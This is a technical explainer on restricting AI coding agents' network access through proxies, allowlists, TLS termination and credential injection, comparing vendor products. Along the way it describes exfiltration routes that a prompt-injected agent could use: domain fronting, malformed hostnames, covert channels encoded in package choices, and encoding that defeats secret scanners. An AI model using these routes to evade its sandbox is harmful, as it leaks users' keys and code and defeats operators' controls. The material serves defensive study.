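### Three places to find the hostname

The destination of a web connection made through a proxy can appear in the CONNECT request, the Server Name Indication field and the HTTP Host header. Encryption normally hides only the Host header from the proxy. Ordinary programs use the same name in all three, but malicious code can use different ones.

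If the proxy checks only the CONNECT request, it looks up the allowed name itself and connects to the resulting address. A program that later gives a different name can reach only sites served from that address. This limit is weak if a hosting provider serves thousands of unrelated sites from the same machines. Asking for one site in the visible part of a connection and another in the encrypted part is called domain fronting. Anthropic warns that code in Claude Code's sandbox may be able to use domain fronting to reach unlisted hosts, because the built-in proxy relies on the name the client supplies.

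A firewall that intercepts direct connections receives no CONNECT request, so it typically relies on the Server Name Indication for the destination's name. The program has already chosen an IP address, and if the firewall forwards the connection there, malicious code can send an allowed name while connecting to an unrelated server. The firewall can prevent this by looking up the name itself and using the resulting address instead of the program's.

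To catch a false Host header, the proxy has to decrypt the connection. OpenShell did this by default in late 2026, according to NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance*. Even when the operator has set no rules for individual requests, the proxy requires the host named in each HTTP request to match the connection's destination. This check can't cover non-HTTP traffic or destinations where the operator has turned off decryption. But NVIDIA's *Customize Sandbox Policies* says that OpenShell does not inspect traffic to destinations that have no request rules. The two pages are hard to reconcile, so an operator who depends on the check should test it.

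### What Encrypted Client Hello hides from a filter

Encrypted Client Hello (ECH), the extension that encrypts the Server Name Indication, gives the client two versions of its opening message. The readable outer version carries a public name, usually the hosting provider's, and the encrypted inner version names the actual site. The client encrypts the inner version using a public key that it normally gets from a DNS record. *Encrypted Client Hello* (Ullrich, 2026) notes that a companion standard for distributing these keys through DNS appeared at the same time as the main one.

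ECH makes little difference to a proxy that works from the CONNECT request, because the client still has to name the destination in that request. The proxy only loses the ability to compare that name with the one in the handshake. But a firewall that relies on the handshake sees only the outer name, so it has to either allow every site behind that name or block them all. *The Fragile Privacy of Encrypted Client Hello* (Hajda, Oezdil and colleagues) reports individual configurations that put more than a million domains behind one outer name. *Encrypted Client Hello Deployment Considerations* (Campling, Vixie and colleagues, 2026), a draft rather than a standard, discusses the effects on schools and companies that filter traffic.

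A firewall that instead refused any connection containing the ECH extension would also block much normal traffic, because clients that support ECH put a dummy version of the extension in their ordinary connections.

The practical effect of ECH depends on how widely it is used. Hajda and colleagues scanned 13.4 million domains in February 2025 and found active ECH on 8.2% of them. Cloudflare was responsible for 99.99% of those. Between April and September 2025, about one in five Firefox users made at least one ECH connection a day. Chrome also supported ECH, but in early 2026 OpenSSL, the encryption library that many command-line tools use, did not. A browsing agent was therefore more likely to use ECH than a package installer. Most of these figures predate the final standard, and adoption may have grown since.

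An operator who controls DNS has some protection against ECH. Rescorla and colleagues point out that ECH alone isn't enough to conceal the site, because unencrypted DNS queries and the server's IP address may still reveal it. A client also needs a key to encrypt the name, so a sandbox that blocks direct DNS lookups, as Claude Code's does, should prevent most uses of ECH from inside it.

### When two programs read one name differently

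The filter checks a name, but other software, often the operating system's resolver, looks it up. The two may follow different rules about which characters are valid or where the name ends, so the filter could approve one host while the machine connects to another. A proxy can avoid this by rejecting malformed names and giving the resolver the exact name the filter checked.

Claude Code had a flaw of this kind in early 2026. A malformed hostname could pass the filter as an allowed domain while the operating system connected to a different one. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that its security team had found the flaw itself and released a fix in version 2.1.88 on 31 March, three days before Guan reported it. Guan dates the fix to version 2.1.90 in April, and objects that Anthropic assigned no public vulnerability identifier and left the flaw out of its release notes. The missing notice matters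 more to users than the dispute over credit, because someone running an older version had no obvious reason to update.

The rules themselves can also be ambiguous. IPv6 addresses, the newer and longer form of IP address, contain colons, and a colon also separates an address from a port. The entry `::1:443` could therefore be a whole address or an address followed by port 443. In a deny list, Claude Code blocks every valid reading. In an allow list, it uses the reading with a port if that one is valid, and otherwise may drop the entry. Both choices are cautious. But a deny entry with no valid reading blocks nothing, so a typo can remove a protection the administrator believes is in place. Writing the address in square brackets avoids the ambiguity.

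### Why IP rules are weak for public sites

An ordinary firewall can enforce a rule based on IP addresses without knowing any hostname. Such a rule works for every protocol, and ECH doesn't affect it.

For public sites, though, IP address rules are unreliable because sites share addresses and change them. A rule that allows a package registry's address can also open other sites at that address, and it cuts the agent off when the registry moves to a new one. Allowing the hosting provider's whole address range would keep the registry reachable if it moved within that range, but would also open every other site there. A hostname rule still works when the registry moves, and the operator can see what it permits by reading it.

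IP rules work better on a company's own network, where a database may keep one address for years and share it with nothing else. OpenShell lets an operator permit a single internal address or a small range.

### Allowed names that lead inside the network

A proxy that filters by hostname still needs to check the IP address, because whoever controls an allowed domain can point it at an internal machine. Products mostly handle the local machine's addresses and the cloud metadata service in the same way, but they differ in how they handle private company networks.

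Claude Code connects to private addresses, and Codex by default doesn't. OpenShell allows a private address if the operator has written out in full the name that resolves to it. If only a wildcard matches the name, OpenShell refuses the private address unless the operator has also listed the address range. Under the example list, `build.example.com` on a private network would work in Claude Code, but OpenShell would refuse it because only `*.example.com` matches it. This compromise seems sensible, because someone who writes out `build.example.com` presumably knows that it is an internal server, while a wildcard matches names that the operator may never have seen.

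OpenShell always blocks the machine's loopback address (the one it uses to contact itself) and the address range that contains the metadata service, and it won't load a policy that permits either. Claude Code lets users make exceptions by listing the IP address, since developers often give a test site on their own machine a hostname. If they leave out the port, sandboxed commands can reach every service at that address. Claude Code's check applies only to hostnames. When a command requests an IP address directly, the allowed domains and the permission mode determine whether the request is allowed.

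A model can't reliably check addresses itself, but a check in the proxy gives the same result whichever model is running. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* tested whether an attacker could manipulate an agent in a purpose-built web application into making arbitrary requests from the server. Susceptibility varied substantially among the seven models tested across five scenarios.

### Rules that name the program as well

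An ordinary allowlist applies to everything in the sandbox. If the package installer may contact `pypi.org`, so may any script the agent writes. OpenShell's policy entries instead list both destinations and programs, and the proxy allows a connection only if its destination and program match the same entry. In one of NVIDIA's examples, the installers pip and uv may contact `pypi.org` and `files.pythonhosted.org`. With no other entry for those hosts, the downloader curl can't reach them.

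OpenShell identifies a program by what the sandbox's trusted boundary observes about it, including its location on disk, because malicious code could give a false name. The first time a program runs, OpenShell records a SHA-256 hash, a fingerprint of the file's contents. OpenShell later refuses a connection if the hash no longer matches, or if the evidence of the program's identity is missing or contradictory. An agent therefore can't gain an installer's access by overwriting the installer after its first use. This assumes the original file was genuine. OpenShell helps protect that file by keeping the system folders read-only by default.

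OpenShell also accepts a match with any program that launched the one making the connection. This is convenient when an installer starts helper programs. But one of NVIDIA's sample policies, for read-only access to GitHub, lists the Claude program. Claude starts the agent's shell commands, so that entry seems to give all of them the same access. An operator who wants the rule to distinguish the installer from other programs has to leave the agent off the list.

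Adding several destinations in one update command can also weaken the separation, because every program named in the command gains access to all of them. Removing a destination may not take full effect immediately. OpenShell applies the new policy to the next connection, and to the next request on connections whose HTTP requests it reads, but it doesn't interrupt a raw stream that is already open.

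### What happens to an unlisted host

Whoever decides about a host on neither list, the setting also determines how long an approval lasts. These were the options in Claude Code in October 2026 and in OpenShell in late 2026:

| Who decides | Product and setting | What an approval permits |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Claude Code, strict allowlist | No approval is possible; someone has to change the list |
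| The administrator, in advance | Claude Code, managed domains only | Only the administrator's rules count |
| The user | Claude Code, "Yes" | The host, for the rest of the session |
| The user | Claude Code, "Yes, and don't ask again" | The host, in future sessions too |
| A second model | Claude Code, auto mode | The listed hosts, for one command while it runs |
| The operator | OpenShell | The destination, until someone destroys and recreates the sandbox |

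Auto mode gives the narrowest approval. Claude attaches the hosts it needs to each command, and a second model, the classifier, reviews the hosts and the command together. If the command then tries to contact a host that wasn't listed, the proxy blocks the connection without requesting approval. Claude can rerun the command with the host added, but the classifier has to review it again. The classifier can't override a deny rule or a locked list.

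When a user approves a host for a session, the approval applies to every later request to that host in the session, whatever its purpose. For example, a user might allow a code-hosting site so that the agent can download a library. If the agent later reads an issue written by a stranger and follows an instruction in it to contact the same site, Claude Code doesn't ask for approval again, although the user would probably have refused the second request.

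NVIDIA's AI red team, which tests the company's systems by attacking them, recommends requiring approval each time a connection falls outside the rules. It considers one approval inadequate for many runs. NVIDIA's own OpenShell doesn't follow this advice, because approving a destination adds it to the sandbox's policy, where it remains after restarts. Claude Code's auto mode comes closer, but a model gives the approval rather than the person the red team wanted. But people who have to approve every such connection may see so many prompts that they stop reading them.

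In Claude Code, choosing "Yes, and don't ask again" normally saves the rule in the current project's local settings. When the administrator has made the sandbox mandatory, Claude Code ignores project settings that would loosen it, so it saves the rule in the user's personal settings, where it applies to every project. To prevent developers from opening hosts across all their projects, the administrator also has to lock the domain list.

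## Inspecting requests and keeping credentials outside the sandbox

A proxy that checks only hostnames treats every request to an allowed host the same way. If the allowlist contains `github.com`, the proxy can't distinguish an agent downloading a public library from one uploading a private repository to a stranger's account, because the rest of the request is encrypted.

Claude Code's built-in proxy worked this way by default in October 2026. Anthropic advises anyone who needs to inspect traffic to replace the built-in proxy with one that decrypts connections.

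### How TLS termination works

When an installer connects to pypi.org, the server presents a certificate, a signed statement that ties the name to an encryption key. The installer accepts the certificate if a certificate authority it trusts has signed it. An operator who wants to read the traffic creates a private certificate authority and adds it to the sandbox's list of trusted ones. The connection then works like this:

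1. The installer asks the proxy for pypi.org, and the proxy checks the hostname as before.
2. The proxy answers the TLS handshake itself, with a certificate for pypi.org signed by the private authority. The installer accepts it.
3. The installer encrypts its request with keys it has agreed with the proxy, so the proxy can decrypt it.
4. The proxy compares the request with its rules, and may change it.
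5. The proxy opens a second encrypted connection to the real pypi.org. It has to check the real certificate, because the installer no longer can.
6. The proxy forwards the request and passes the response back.

An attacker who did this without permission would be carrying out a man-in-the-middle attack, which is why some products label the feature "MITM".

Some programs don't work with such a proxy. A program that pins certificates accepts only a particular certificate or authority, to defeat interception. Others keep their own list of trusted authorities and fail until someone adds the private one. The usual remedy is to exempt the affected hosts from decryption, but the proxy can then check only their hostnames. Docker's sandbox integration for Docker Desktop, which Docker had deprecated by July 2026, had options for such exemptions.

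An organisation that inspects traffic to prevent data theft may also have to accept a new way for data to leave. The tools that fail certificate checks in Claude Code's macOS sandbox can work behind a decrypting proxy only if the user turns on `enableWeakerNetworkIsolation`, which lets sandboxed commands contact the system service that verifies certificates. Anthropic's *settings reference* warns that this opens a potential route for exfiltration through that service.

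The proxy also becomes a valuable target because it holds passwords and private code in plain text. Anyone who steals the private authority's key can impersonate any site to programs that trust that authority. Claude Code can create an authority for a single session, which limits how long a stolen key is useful. It doesn't let a repository's settings supply an authority, since the repository's author could then choose one whose key they hold.

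In OpenAI's Codex, the local proxy's audit log leaves out full addresses, presumably because they can contain secrets, but this means an investigator can't use the log to work out what data left the sandbox. A separate small proxy holds the user's key for OpenAI's model service. OpenAI restricts this proxy to one method and one path, forbids query strings (the part of an address after a question mark), and hardens the process to make the key difficult to copy from memory.

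### Rules about what a request may do

The simplest rule for filtering requests is to allow only the HTTP methods meant for reading. As of May 2026, OpenAI let users of cloud Codex restrict an environment to GET, HEAD (which fetches only a response's headers) and OPTIONS (which asks what a server supports). In OpenAI's example, a planted instruction tells the agent to send a commit message to the attacker with POST. This setting would block that request even if the attacker's server were on the allowlist.

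A method rule works only if the proxy can read the HTTP method. Codex's local proxy has a similar "limited" mode, but according to OpenAI's *network proxy*, as of January 2026 the restriction didn't apply to HTTPS. Most package registries and APIs use HTTPS, so the mode restricted very little. In February, OpenAI added TLS termination, which lets the proxy decrypt HTTPS traffic, but left it off by default. By April, limited mode blocked HTTPS connections unless the user had turned on decryption. This is inconvenient, but the mode no longer lets HTTPS requests through unchecked.

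With decryption on, Codex also accepts rules for individual hosts. OpenAI's *codex-network-proxy*, the proxy's README from April 2026, explains that these rules can match a request's method, the start of its path, its query string and its headers. The sample rule for `api.github.com` covers POST and PUT requests under `/repos/openai/`, so an agent could submit changes to OpenAI's repositories but not to anyone else's. Once a host has any such rule, Codex refuses all requests to that host that don't match one, so with only the sample rule in place, the agent couldn't read from `api.github.com` at all.

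The sample rule also removes any key the agent supplied and inserts the operator's. Without this step, a planted instruction could include the attacker's own key, and the agent would upload the data to the attacker's account on a permitted service. Data could leave Claude Cowork this way until Anthropic had its proxy check the token on each request.

In April 2026, Codex's rules couldn't match the body of a request, so a POST to a permitted path could contain anything. Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) describes a more general tool. The operator writes a short JavaScript program, called an outbound Worker, that receives each HTTP request from the sandbox and can log, change or refuse it. One of Cloudflare's samples refuses every method except GET and logs each refused attempt. An operator could also write a rule about request size in the Worker. But a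 bug in the Worker can let data out, because the operator's code is now part of the sandbox's boundary.

### How much data fits in a read request

A GET request still carries data, because the agent chooses the address. An API key fits in one URL, and the server that receives the request can log it. A whole repository doesn't fit. Suppose a proxy lets the agent choose up to 8,000 characters of each URL, or 200 under a stricter rule. Files grow by about a third when a program converts them to plain text, so sending them would take roughly this many GET requests:

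| Data | Requests at 8,000 characters each | Requests at 200 characters each |
|---|---|---|
| API key of 100 characters | 1 | 1 |
| Source file of 30 kilobytes | 5 | 200 |
| Repository of 20 megabytes | 3,334 | 133,334 |

Compression would reduce the larger figures but not change the comparison. Neither size limit protects the key. Even under the looser limit, the agent would need thousands of requests to send out the repository. A cap on the number of requests would stop this, and a person reading the log would probably notice it.

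Method rules also depend on servers following convention. A server can change data in response to a GET request. Git uses POST even to download a repository over HTTPS, so a rule that blocks POST and is meant to allow only reads also blocks that download.

### Adding the key after the request has left

A key is short enough to leak through almost any gap in the network restrictions, so it is safer to keep it out of the sandbox. Developers usually give an agent access to a paid or private service by putting the key in an environment variable, where any command can read it. Cloudflare discusses an alternative in which the sandbox proves its identity and receives a short-lived token. A stolen token is then useful only briefly, but many services don't support this method. With credential injection, a proxy adds the key to each outgoing request, so the sandbox never receives a usable one.

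Claude Code's cloud sessions support this through "network secrets". The user stores a key and lists the hosts that should receive it, and can't view the key again after saving. Suppose a company's ticket tracker has an API at `api.example.com`, and the agent needs to read ticket 42. As of November 2026, according to Anthropic, the request would go as follows:

1. The agent runs a command that requests ticket 42 from `api.example.com` without a key.
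2. The request leaves the session's virtual machine and reaches Anthropic's proxy.
3. The proxy finds `api.example.com` among the hosts listed for the secret and adds a header containing the key. To do this to an HTTPS request, it has to decrypt it.
4. The tracker receives an ordinary authenticated request and returns the ticket.
5. The agent reads the ticket. The key is in none of the session's files or environment variables.

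If the stranger's issue report hijacks this agent, the agent can't send the stranger the key, but it can still do anything the key permits. It could read every ticket, or delete them if the key allows deletion. It can then try to send the tickets it has read out of the sandbox through any other allowed host. All of this has to happen while the agent is running and through the company's proxy, whereas the stranger could use a stolen key from any machine until somebody revoked it. The company can limit the damage further by issuing a read-only key for a single project.

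The key itself can still leak if a listed host reveals it. A wildcard such as `*.example.com` lets the key go to any subdomain, including one an outsider has taken over. Some test services return the headers they receive, so the agent could read the key in the response. Listing one exact host, and no test services, avoids both leaks.

Adding a network secret lets sessions reach the secret's hosts even if the environment's network setting would otherwise block them, so the domain allowlist no longer shows every permitted destination. The secret also works in every session in the environment, whoever started it, so in an environment shared across a company, a colleague's hijacked agent could use it. Archiving the environment doesn't remove the secret from sessions that are already running.

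Claude Code's setup scripts can't use network secrets, because it connects to the proxy only after the script has finished. In Codex's cloud, setup scripts can read secrets but the agent can't. Codex's design therefore suits a password for a private package registry, while Claude Code's suits a key the agent needs while it works. Claude Code's order also prevents a malicious package that runs during setup from using network secrets.

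Cloudflare's outbound Workers can select a different key for each sandbox by its ID, so an operator could revoke one agent's access without affecting the others. For Cloudflare's own storage service, the agent needs no key. It requests a file from an invented hostname, and the Worker fetches the file from a folder named after that sandbox, so changing the path shouldn't get the agent into another sandbox's folder. But Cloudflare's basic sample for injecting a key adds it to every request to the host, whatever the method or path, so an operator who copies the sample lets the agent do anything the key permits.

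### Claude Code's GitHub proxy

Claude Code's cloud sessions use a separate proxy for GitHub, whatever the environment's network setting. The git program in the virtual machine holds a scoped credential, which the proxy verifies and exchanges for the user's real GitHub token. Someone who stole the scoped credential therefore shouldn't be able to log in to GitHub with it.

The proxy also limits what the agent can do with the real token. As of November 2026, these were the main restrictions:

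- The agent can make GitHub API requests only for repositories attached to the session. The proxy also refuses to download source archives of other repositories, even public ones.
- The agent can push changes to a branch, but it can't delete a branch or push anything else, such as a tag.
- The proxy refuses all requests in GraphQL, a query language that GitHub offers alongside its ordinary API. A GraphQL request names its repository in the body, so a rule on paths couldn't confine it, which is presumably the reason.

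The proxy doesn't restrict which branch a push can update. InfoQ's *Anthropic Adds Sandboxing and Web Access to Claude Code* reported in late 2025 that the proxy checked the contents of a push, for instance to make sure it went only to the configured branch. A team that still relies on that report might leave its main branch open to a hijacked agent. Anthropic now advises protecting branches with GitHub's own rules.

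A user can undo part of this protection by setting a GitHub token as an environment variable. The token then enters the virtual machine unchanged, where any command can read it. The repository limit also doesn't stop the agent from reading files in strangers' public repositories, including any instructions planted in them. Those files come from a different host, `raw.githubusercontent.com`, which the GitHub proxy doesn't handle and the default allowlist permits.

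A hijacked agent still has considerable power within the attached repositories. If one of them is public, the agent could push private files there or post their contents in a comment. Users working on private code can reduce this risk by not attaching public repositories to the same session.

### Masking credentials on a developer's own machine

On a personal computer, the keys are usually on the disk already. Claude Code's local sandbox lets commands read most of the disk by default, including credential files. As of October 2026, it protected only the files and variables the user had listed. The user can hide each one completely or mask it. A sandboxed command that reads a masked credential gets a placeholder that lasts for one session. When the command sends the placeholder to a permitted host, the proxy replaces it with the real value.

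Masking requires the proxy to terminate TLS, which Claude Code's local proxy can now do. The setting, `network.tlsTerminate`, was experimental and off by default in October 2026 and remained so in late November. It decrypts traffic so that the proxy can insert credentials, but it doesn't add content filtering. If a user masks a key without turning on this setting, the server receives the placeholder and refuses the login, so the key isn't exposed.

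Two other defaults are less safe. If the user doesn't say which hosts should receive a masked credential, the proxy inserts the real value in requests to every allowed domain. A hijacked agent could then send the placeholder to an allowed site that publishes what it receives, and the proxy would supply the real key. Naming the hosts for each credential prevents this. The second default applies when the user masks part of a file by giving a pattern that identifies the secret. If the pattern matches nothing, Claude Code warns the user but lets commands read the real file. Anthropic recommends hiding the whole file if it might contain a secret that the pattern could miss.

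Masking files works only on Linux and WSL2. On macOS, Claude Code blocks the file instead, and tools that need it can't log in from the sandbox.

Replacing a placeholder with the real key isn't enough for requests to Amazon's cloud service, because a program uses its secret key to sign each request and sends the signature rather than the key. If it signs with a placeholder, the signature is wrong. Claude Code's proxy recognises such requests and signs them again with the real key. It can't re-sign some of them, such as streaming uploads, and rejects those by default.

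### Lampson's confinement problem

A request can pass every rule on method, path and headers and still contain hidden data. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes this problem for a customer who runs someone else's program on private data and wants to be sure it can't pass the data to the program's owner. A leak generally leaves the customer no evidence, whereas a program that gives wrong answers at least leaves the answers as evidence.

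Lampson listed ways the program could leak and sorted them into three kinds:

- Storage channels use something the program can write and another program can read, such as a temporary file.
- Legitimate channels are ones the program needs for its work. Lampson's example is the bill, which the owner has to receive and in which the program can encode data.
- Covert channels were never meant to carry information. A program can vary how heavily it uses the machine, for example, and another program can detect the changes in speed.

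The bill is much like an agent's permitted web request. Lampson calculated that restricting the bill's format could reduce the hidden data to "a few bits or tens of bits", but reducing it to zero would take much more drastic measures. Even if the channel is noisy, a program that has any effect an outsider can measure can get a message through with a suitable code, although perhaps very slowly.

An agent can send data through its choice of ordinary requests. Choosing one of *N* permitted options conveys log₂ *N* bits. If an agent may download any of 1,024 packages, each choice conveys 10 bits to anyone who can see it. A key of 100 characters drawn from a 64-character alphabet contains 600 bits, so 60 downloads would convey it. Every request would have a permitted method and path, and none would contain any part of the key.

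Lampson thought it was possible in principle to close such channels. Under his "masking" rule (unrelated to the masking of credentials), the customer determines everything the program puts into a channel. The customer might calculate the bill from a published price list, for instance. A developer could apply the same rule to packages by fixing the list of downloads before the agent reads the stranger's issue, so that the agent can't hide a message in its choice of downloads.

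Covert channels are harder to close. The operating system would have to hide the program's effect on the machine, perhaps by slowing the program down or adding meaningless disk activity. Lampson warned that this could take a lot of computing resources, and suggested limiting a channel's capacity as a less demanding alternative for customers who could tolerate some leakage. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner replied in 1975 that storage and legitimate channels could be closed with little loss of efficiency, but that closing covert channels seemed to impose an unreasonable performance penalty. His optimism about legitimate channels is hard to apply to a coding agent with web access, because a bill can follow a fixed formula, while the agent is useful partly because it decides what to request.

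### Scanning for secrets and limiting volume

A proxy that can read requests can also search them for secrets. It can look for known values or for patterns, such as the prefixes many services put on their keys. This catches accidental leaks, such as when an agent pastes a log containing a password into a bug report, and deliberate ones in which a planted instruction simply tells the agent to send the key.

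A scanner doesn't reliably catch an agent that disguises the data. An agent with a shell can run any program before sending a request, so it could encrypt the key or split it across several requests. The attacker needs only one encoding that the scanner doesn't recognise. The operator could have the scanner refuse any text that looks random, but package downloads and web logins are full of such text, so much ordinary work would fail. Even a perfect scanner of individual requests would miss the message in the package example, because the sequence of requests carries it.

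A clean scan therefore doesn't show that no data left the sandbox. An operator who allowlists a broad destination because a scanner will check the traffic is relying on the scanner to catch every leak, which it can't do.

Volume limits can stop a leak even when the proxy doesn't recognise the secret. If a session can send at most 10,000 characters of its own choosing, the agent can't send out a 20-megabyte repository by that route, however it encodes the data. The limit has to cover the whole session, because an agent can divide a large file among many small requests. Anthropic lists rate limiting among the functions of the proxy for its cloud sessions but doesn't state the rate. Volume limits work best where normal traffic is mostly inbound, as it is for package installation. They work poorly for `git push`, since a legitimate push can be large.

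Credential injection and volume limits protect different things. Injection keeps a valuable key out of the sandbox, since the key is too short for any practical volume limit to protect. A volume limit protects the source code, which the agent has to be able to read. Neither protects short pieces of information in the agent's working files, such as a customer's medical diagnosis or the location of an unfixed security flaw. The agent may need to read these to do its job, and a single permitted request can send them out of the sandbox.

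## Default settings and preset domain lists in current products

The default settings for where an agent's commands can connect vary widely, even between the local and cloud versions of one product. The table shows the defaults for seven products, including Kiro Web, a cloud coding agent from Amazon. The dates are those of the vendors' documentation.

| Product and date | Default access for commands | Preset list | Custom domains | Administrator control |
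|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex cloud, May 2026 | No internet in the agent phase | 71 entries, off | Set for each environment | No organisation-wide list described |
| Codex on the user's machine, June 2026 | No network without approval | None | Set in the user's configuration | Domain lists and a lock |
| Claude Code on the user's machine, October 2026 | No network limit, because the sandbox is off | None | Set in settings files or approved at a prompt | Mandatory sandbox, domain lists and a lock |
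| Claude Code cloud, November 2026 | Hosts on the preset list | On | Set for each environment | Shared environments, but no organisation-wide list |
| GitHub Copilot cloud agent, August 2026 | GitHub's own hosts and the preset list | On | Set for a repository or an organisation | Firewall, preset list and custom rules |
| Kiro Web, October 2026 | Not stated | 73 entries | Set by the user | None described |
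| GitLab Duo remote jobs, November 2026 | GitLab's own hosts and the machine running the job | About 170 entries, off | Set in the project's configuration file | Domain lists, with or without project additions |

### The same requests under each default

With default settings, an agent can install a package from pypi.org in Claude Code's cloud sessions and in Copilot, because both start with an allowlist that includes Python's registry. The installation fails in GitLab Duo, and in Codex cloud unless a setup script has already installed the package. On a developer's own computer, Codex asks the developer before it runs a command that needs the network.

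If an agent follows a stranger's instruction to send a file to `collector.example.net`, the other products described here refuse the connection or ask first. Claude Code on a developer's own machine may do neither, because its local sandbox is off by default. Until the developer turns it on, permission rules decide whether a command may start, but nothing in Claude Code limits which hosts the command then contacts. Claude Code therefore lets a test script that the developer has allowed to run without a prompt send data to any host.

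When the sandbox is on in auto-allow mode, Claude Code stops asking the developer to approve most sandboxed commands and asks about each new host instead. The list of allowed hosts starts empty, so it asks even about pypi.org the first time. The `/sandbox` panel saves the sandbox setting for the current project only, so a developer who wants the sandbox in every project has to turn it on in the personal settings file.

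Codex cloud and Claude Code cloud also differ in how easily a user can keep the agent offline. In Codex, setup scripts can install packages even if the agent has no internet access. In Claude Code's cloud, the environment's network level also applies to the setup script, so the script can't install packages if the level is None. According to Anthropic, a change of level takes effect in running sessions within about a minute. A user could therefore let the script finish and then switch to None, but the switch would affect every other session in that environment, and the next new session would probably have to run the script again without a network. Connectors and GitHub requests work even at None because they bypass the environment's allowlist.

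Kiro describes three levels of network access but does not say which is the default, so a team using it should check which level its sandboxes start with. "Connections access only" lets the agent clone repositories and open pull requests, "Common dependencies" adds package hosts, and "Open internet" removes the limit. Kiro recommends the narrowest level for tasks that need no outside packages.

### What the preset lists contain

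OpenAI's preset for Codex cloud, also called "Common dependencies", had 71 entries in May 2026. Sorted by main purpose, they fall into these groups:

| Group | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Registries and tools for language packages | 23 | `pypi.org`, `npmjs.org`, `crates.io` |
| Languages, frameworks and build tools | 21 | `nodejs.org`, `gradle.org`, `k8s.io` |
| Operating system packages | 10 | `debian.org`, `ubuntu.com`, `packages.microsoft.com` |
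| Code hosts | 7 | `github.com`, `gitlab.com`, `sourceforge.net` |
| Container registries | 6 | `docker.io`, `ghcr.io`, `quay.io` |
| General company domains | 4 | `google.com`, `microsoft.com`, `azure.com`, `oracle.com` |

Some entries fit more than one group; Launchpad, for instance, hosts both code and packages for Ubuntu. The general company domains are the hardest to justify as dependencies, because the companies use them for much more than developer downloads.

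A few entries are out of date. RubyForge, a code host for Ruby projects, closed in 2014, and Bintray, which served Java packages, closed in 2021. OpenAI says it will keep the list current, so a user who selects the preset also accepts whatever OpenAI adds later. A user who wants a fixed list can start from the empty preset and enter each domain, but must then maintain it.

Kiro's list has the same 71 entries plus `amazonaws.com` and `aws.amazon.com`. GitHub describes Copilot's recommended list by category. It covers operating system packages, container registries and the package registries of about a dozen languages. It also includes certificate authorities, so that programs can check certificates, and the hosts that supply browsers for Playwright, a browser automation tool.

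One of NVIDIA's agent sandboxes has a more selective default. According to NVIDIA's *Network policies*, the baseline leaves out GitHub and messaging services such as Slack and Telegram, and the user adds a preset for each one the agent needs. The user has to make an extra decision during installation, but an agent that doesn't need GitHub gets no access to it.

### Whether an entry covers its subdomains

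Entries in the Codex cloud list most likely cover subdomains, although OpenAI doesn't say whether they do. The list includes `pythonhosted.org` but not `files.pythonhosted.org`, which serves the package files, so ordinary Python package installations would fail if entries didn't cover subdomains. The list also includes both `microsoft.com` and `packages.microsoft.com`, which suggests that entries don't cover subdomains, but the second entry is most likely a redundant one that nobody has removed.

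In OpenAI's local version of Codex, a plain hostname covers only that host, so anyone who copied the cloud list into a local configuration would have to add wildcards. Kiro's custom lists need a leading dot to include subdomains, as in `.example.com`. The entries in Kiro's preset have no leading dot but presumably cover subdomains too, because Python packages wouldn't install otherwise.

In Copilot, a domain entry always covers its subdomains. An entry can also be a full URL, which limits access to one path on one host. For example, an entry for `https://packages.contoso.corp/project-1/` permits everything under that folder but not `project-2` on the same server. URL entries are useful when several teams share a package server and the agent should reach only one team's files.

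The lists for Claude Code cloud and GitLab Duo mark wildcards explicitly and name most other hosts one by one. This is why GitLab's list is more than twice as long as OpenAI's, although it isn't necessarily broader. If OpenAI's `google.com` entry covers subdomains, it allows access to Google's mail and document services. GitLab names only three hosts under that domain, such as `cloud.google.com`.

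Anthropic's and GitLab's lists overlap heavily, but Anthropic's is broader in places. It allows every host under `amazonaws.com` and `googleapis.com`, while GitLab's allows only Amazon's file storage and package service, and a few named Google hosts. Anthropic's list also includes Datadog and Honeycomb, monitoring services built to receive data from customers' programs, while GitLab's omits them. Still, GitLab warns that its list opens a broad set of domains that could be used for exfiltration, and keeps it off by default.

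### Who can add a domain

In Codex cloud, Claude Code cloud and Kiro, a user who configures a personal environment can widen its allowlist without anyone else's approval. In Copilot, only repository administrators and organisation owners can do this, so a developer who assigns it a task may not be able to change the firewall. In GitLab, anyone who can change the project's configuration file can add domains unless an administrator has forbidden it.

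Companies that use Claude Code's cloud have limited control over its network access. An Owner, the most senior role in a Team or Enterprise account, can create an environment with a fixed list of allowed domains, share it with everyone and make it the default. Members can read the shared environment's settings but can't change them. As of November 2026, though, the Owner couldn't apply a list to members' personal environments, so a member could still create one with full network access and run company code in it.

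### Why a setting in a repository is untrusted input

Some products read network settings from the repository the agent is working on, so every developer gets the same allowlist and reviewers can see each change. But anyone who can change the repository may also be able to change the agent's network limits. For example, if a stranger's pull request adds `collector.example.net` to the allowlist and the agent loads its settings from that branch, the proxy will allow uploads to the stranger's server.

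The agent may also be able to edit these files, since they are in its workspace. NVIDIA's rule against agents writing to their own configuration files therefore applies even to changes the user would approve. The company's red team adds that a malicious configuration committed to a shared repository can affect everyone who clones it.

GitLab keeps its network rules in an agent configuration file in the repository. According to GitLab's *Agent configuration file syntax*, it reads this file only from the project's default branch, even when the agent is working on another branch, so a stranger's pull request doesn't affect the rules until someone merges it. GitLab's *Project-level Network Access Control for Remote Flows* lists branch protection and merge request approval as safeguards for the file. Both depend on the project using them, and a reviewer may overlook one new domain in a long change.

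GitHub keeps the lists for Copilot's firewall on a settings page outside the repository's files, so a pull request can't alter them.

Claude Code combines lists from several settings files, normally including the repository's own, so a repository can add domains to a developer's sandbox unless another setting prevents it. Claude Code ignores some of the riskier requests from a repository, such as turning off file isolation or sending masked credentials to a host. If an administrator has made the sandbox mandatory, Claude Code also ignores repository settings that would loosen it, but still applies the repository's deny rules. This is sensible, because a hostile deny rule can break a build but can't grant network access. The protection was added in version 2.1.285, so older installations may not have it.

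Codex makes `.codex`, its configuration folder in the workspace, read-only to the agent. As of June 2026, OpenAI said this applied when the folder existed, but didn't say whether an agent could create the folder in a project that lacked one.

### Organisation controls in GitHub Copilot

Before April 2026, each repository's administrators configured Copilot's firewall. GitHub's *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* announced that organisation administrators could now do four things:

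- turn the firewall on or off for every repository;
- turn the recommended list on or off for every repository;
- add domains that every repository may reach, such as an internal package registry;
- stop repository administrators from adding their own domains.

By default, all these settings stayed under repository-level control, so the update alone changed nothing. An organisation that wants uniform protection has to turn on each control.

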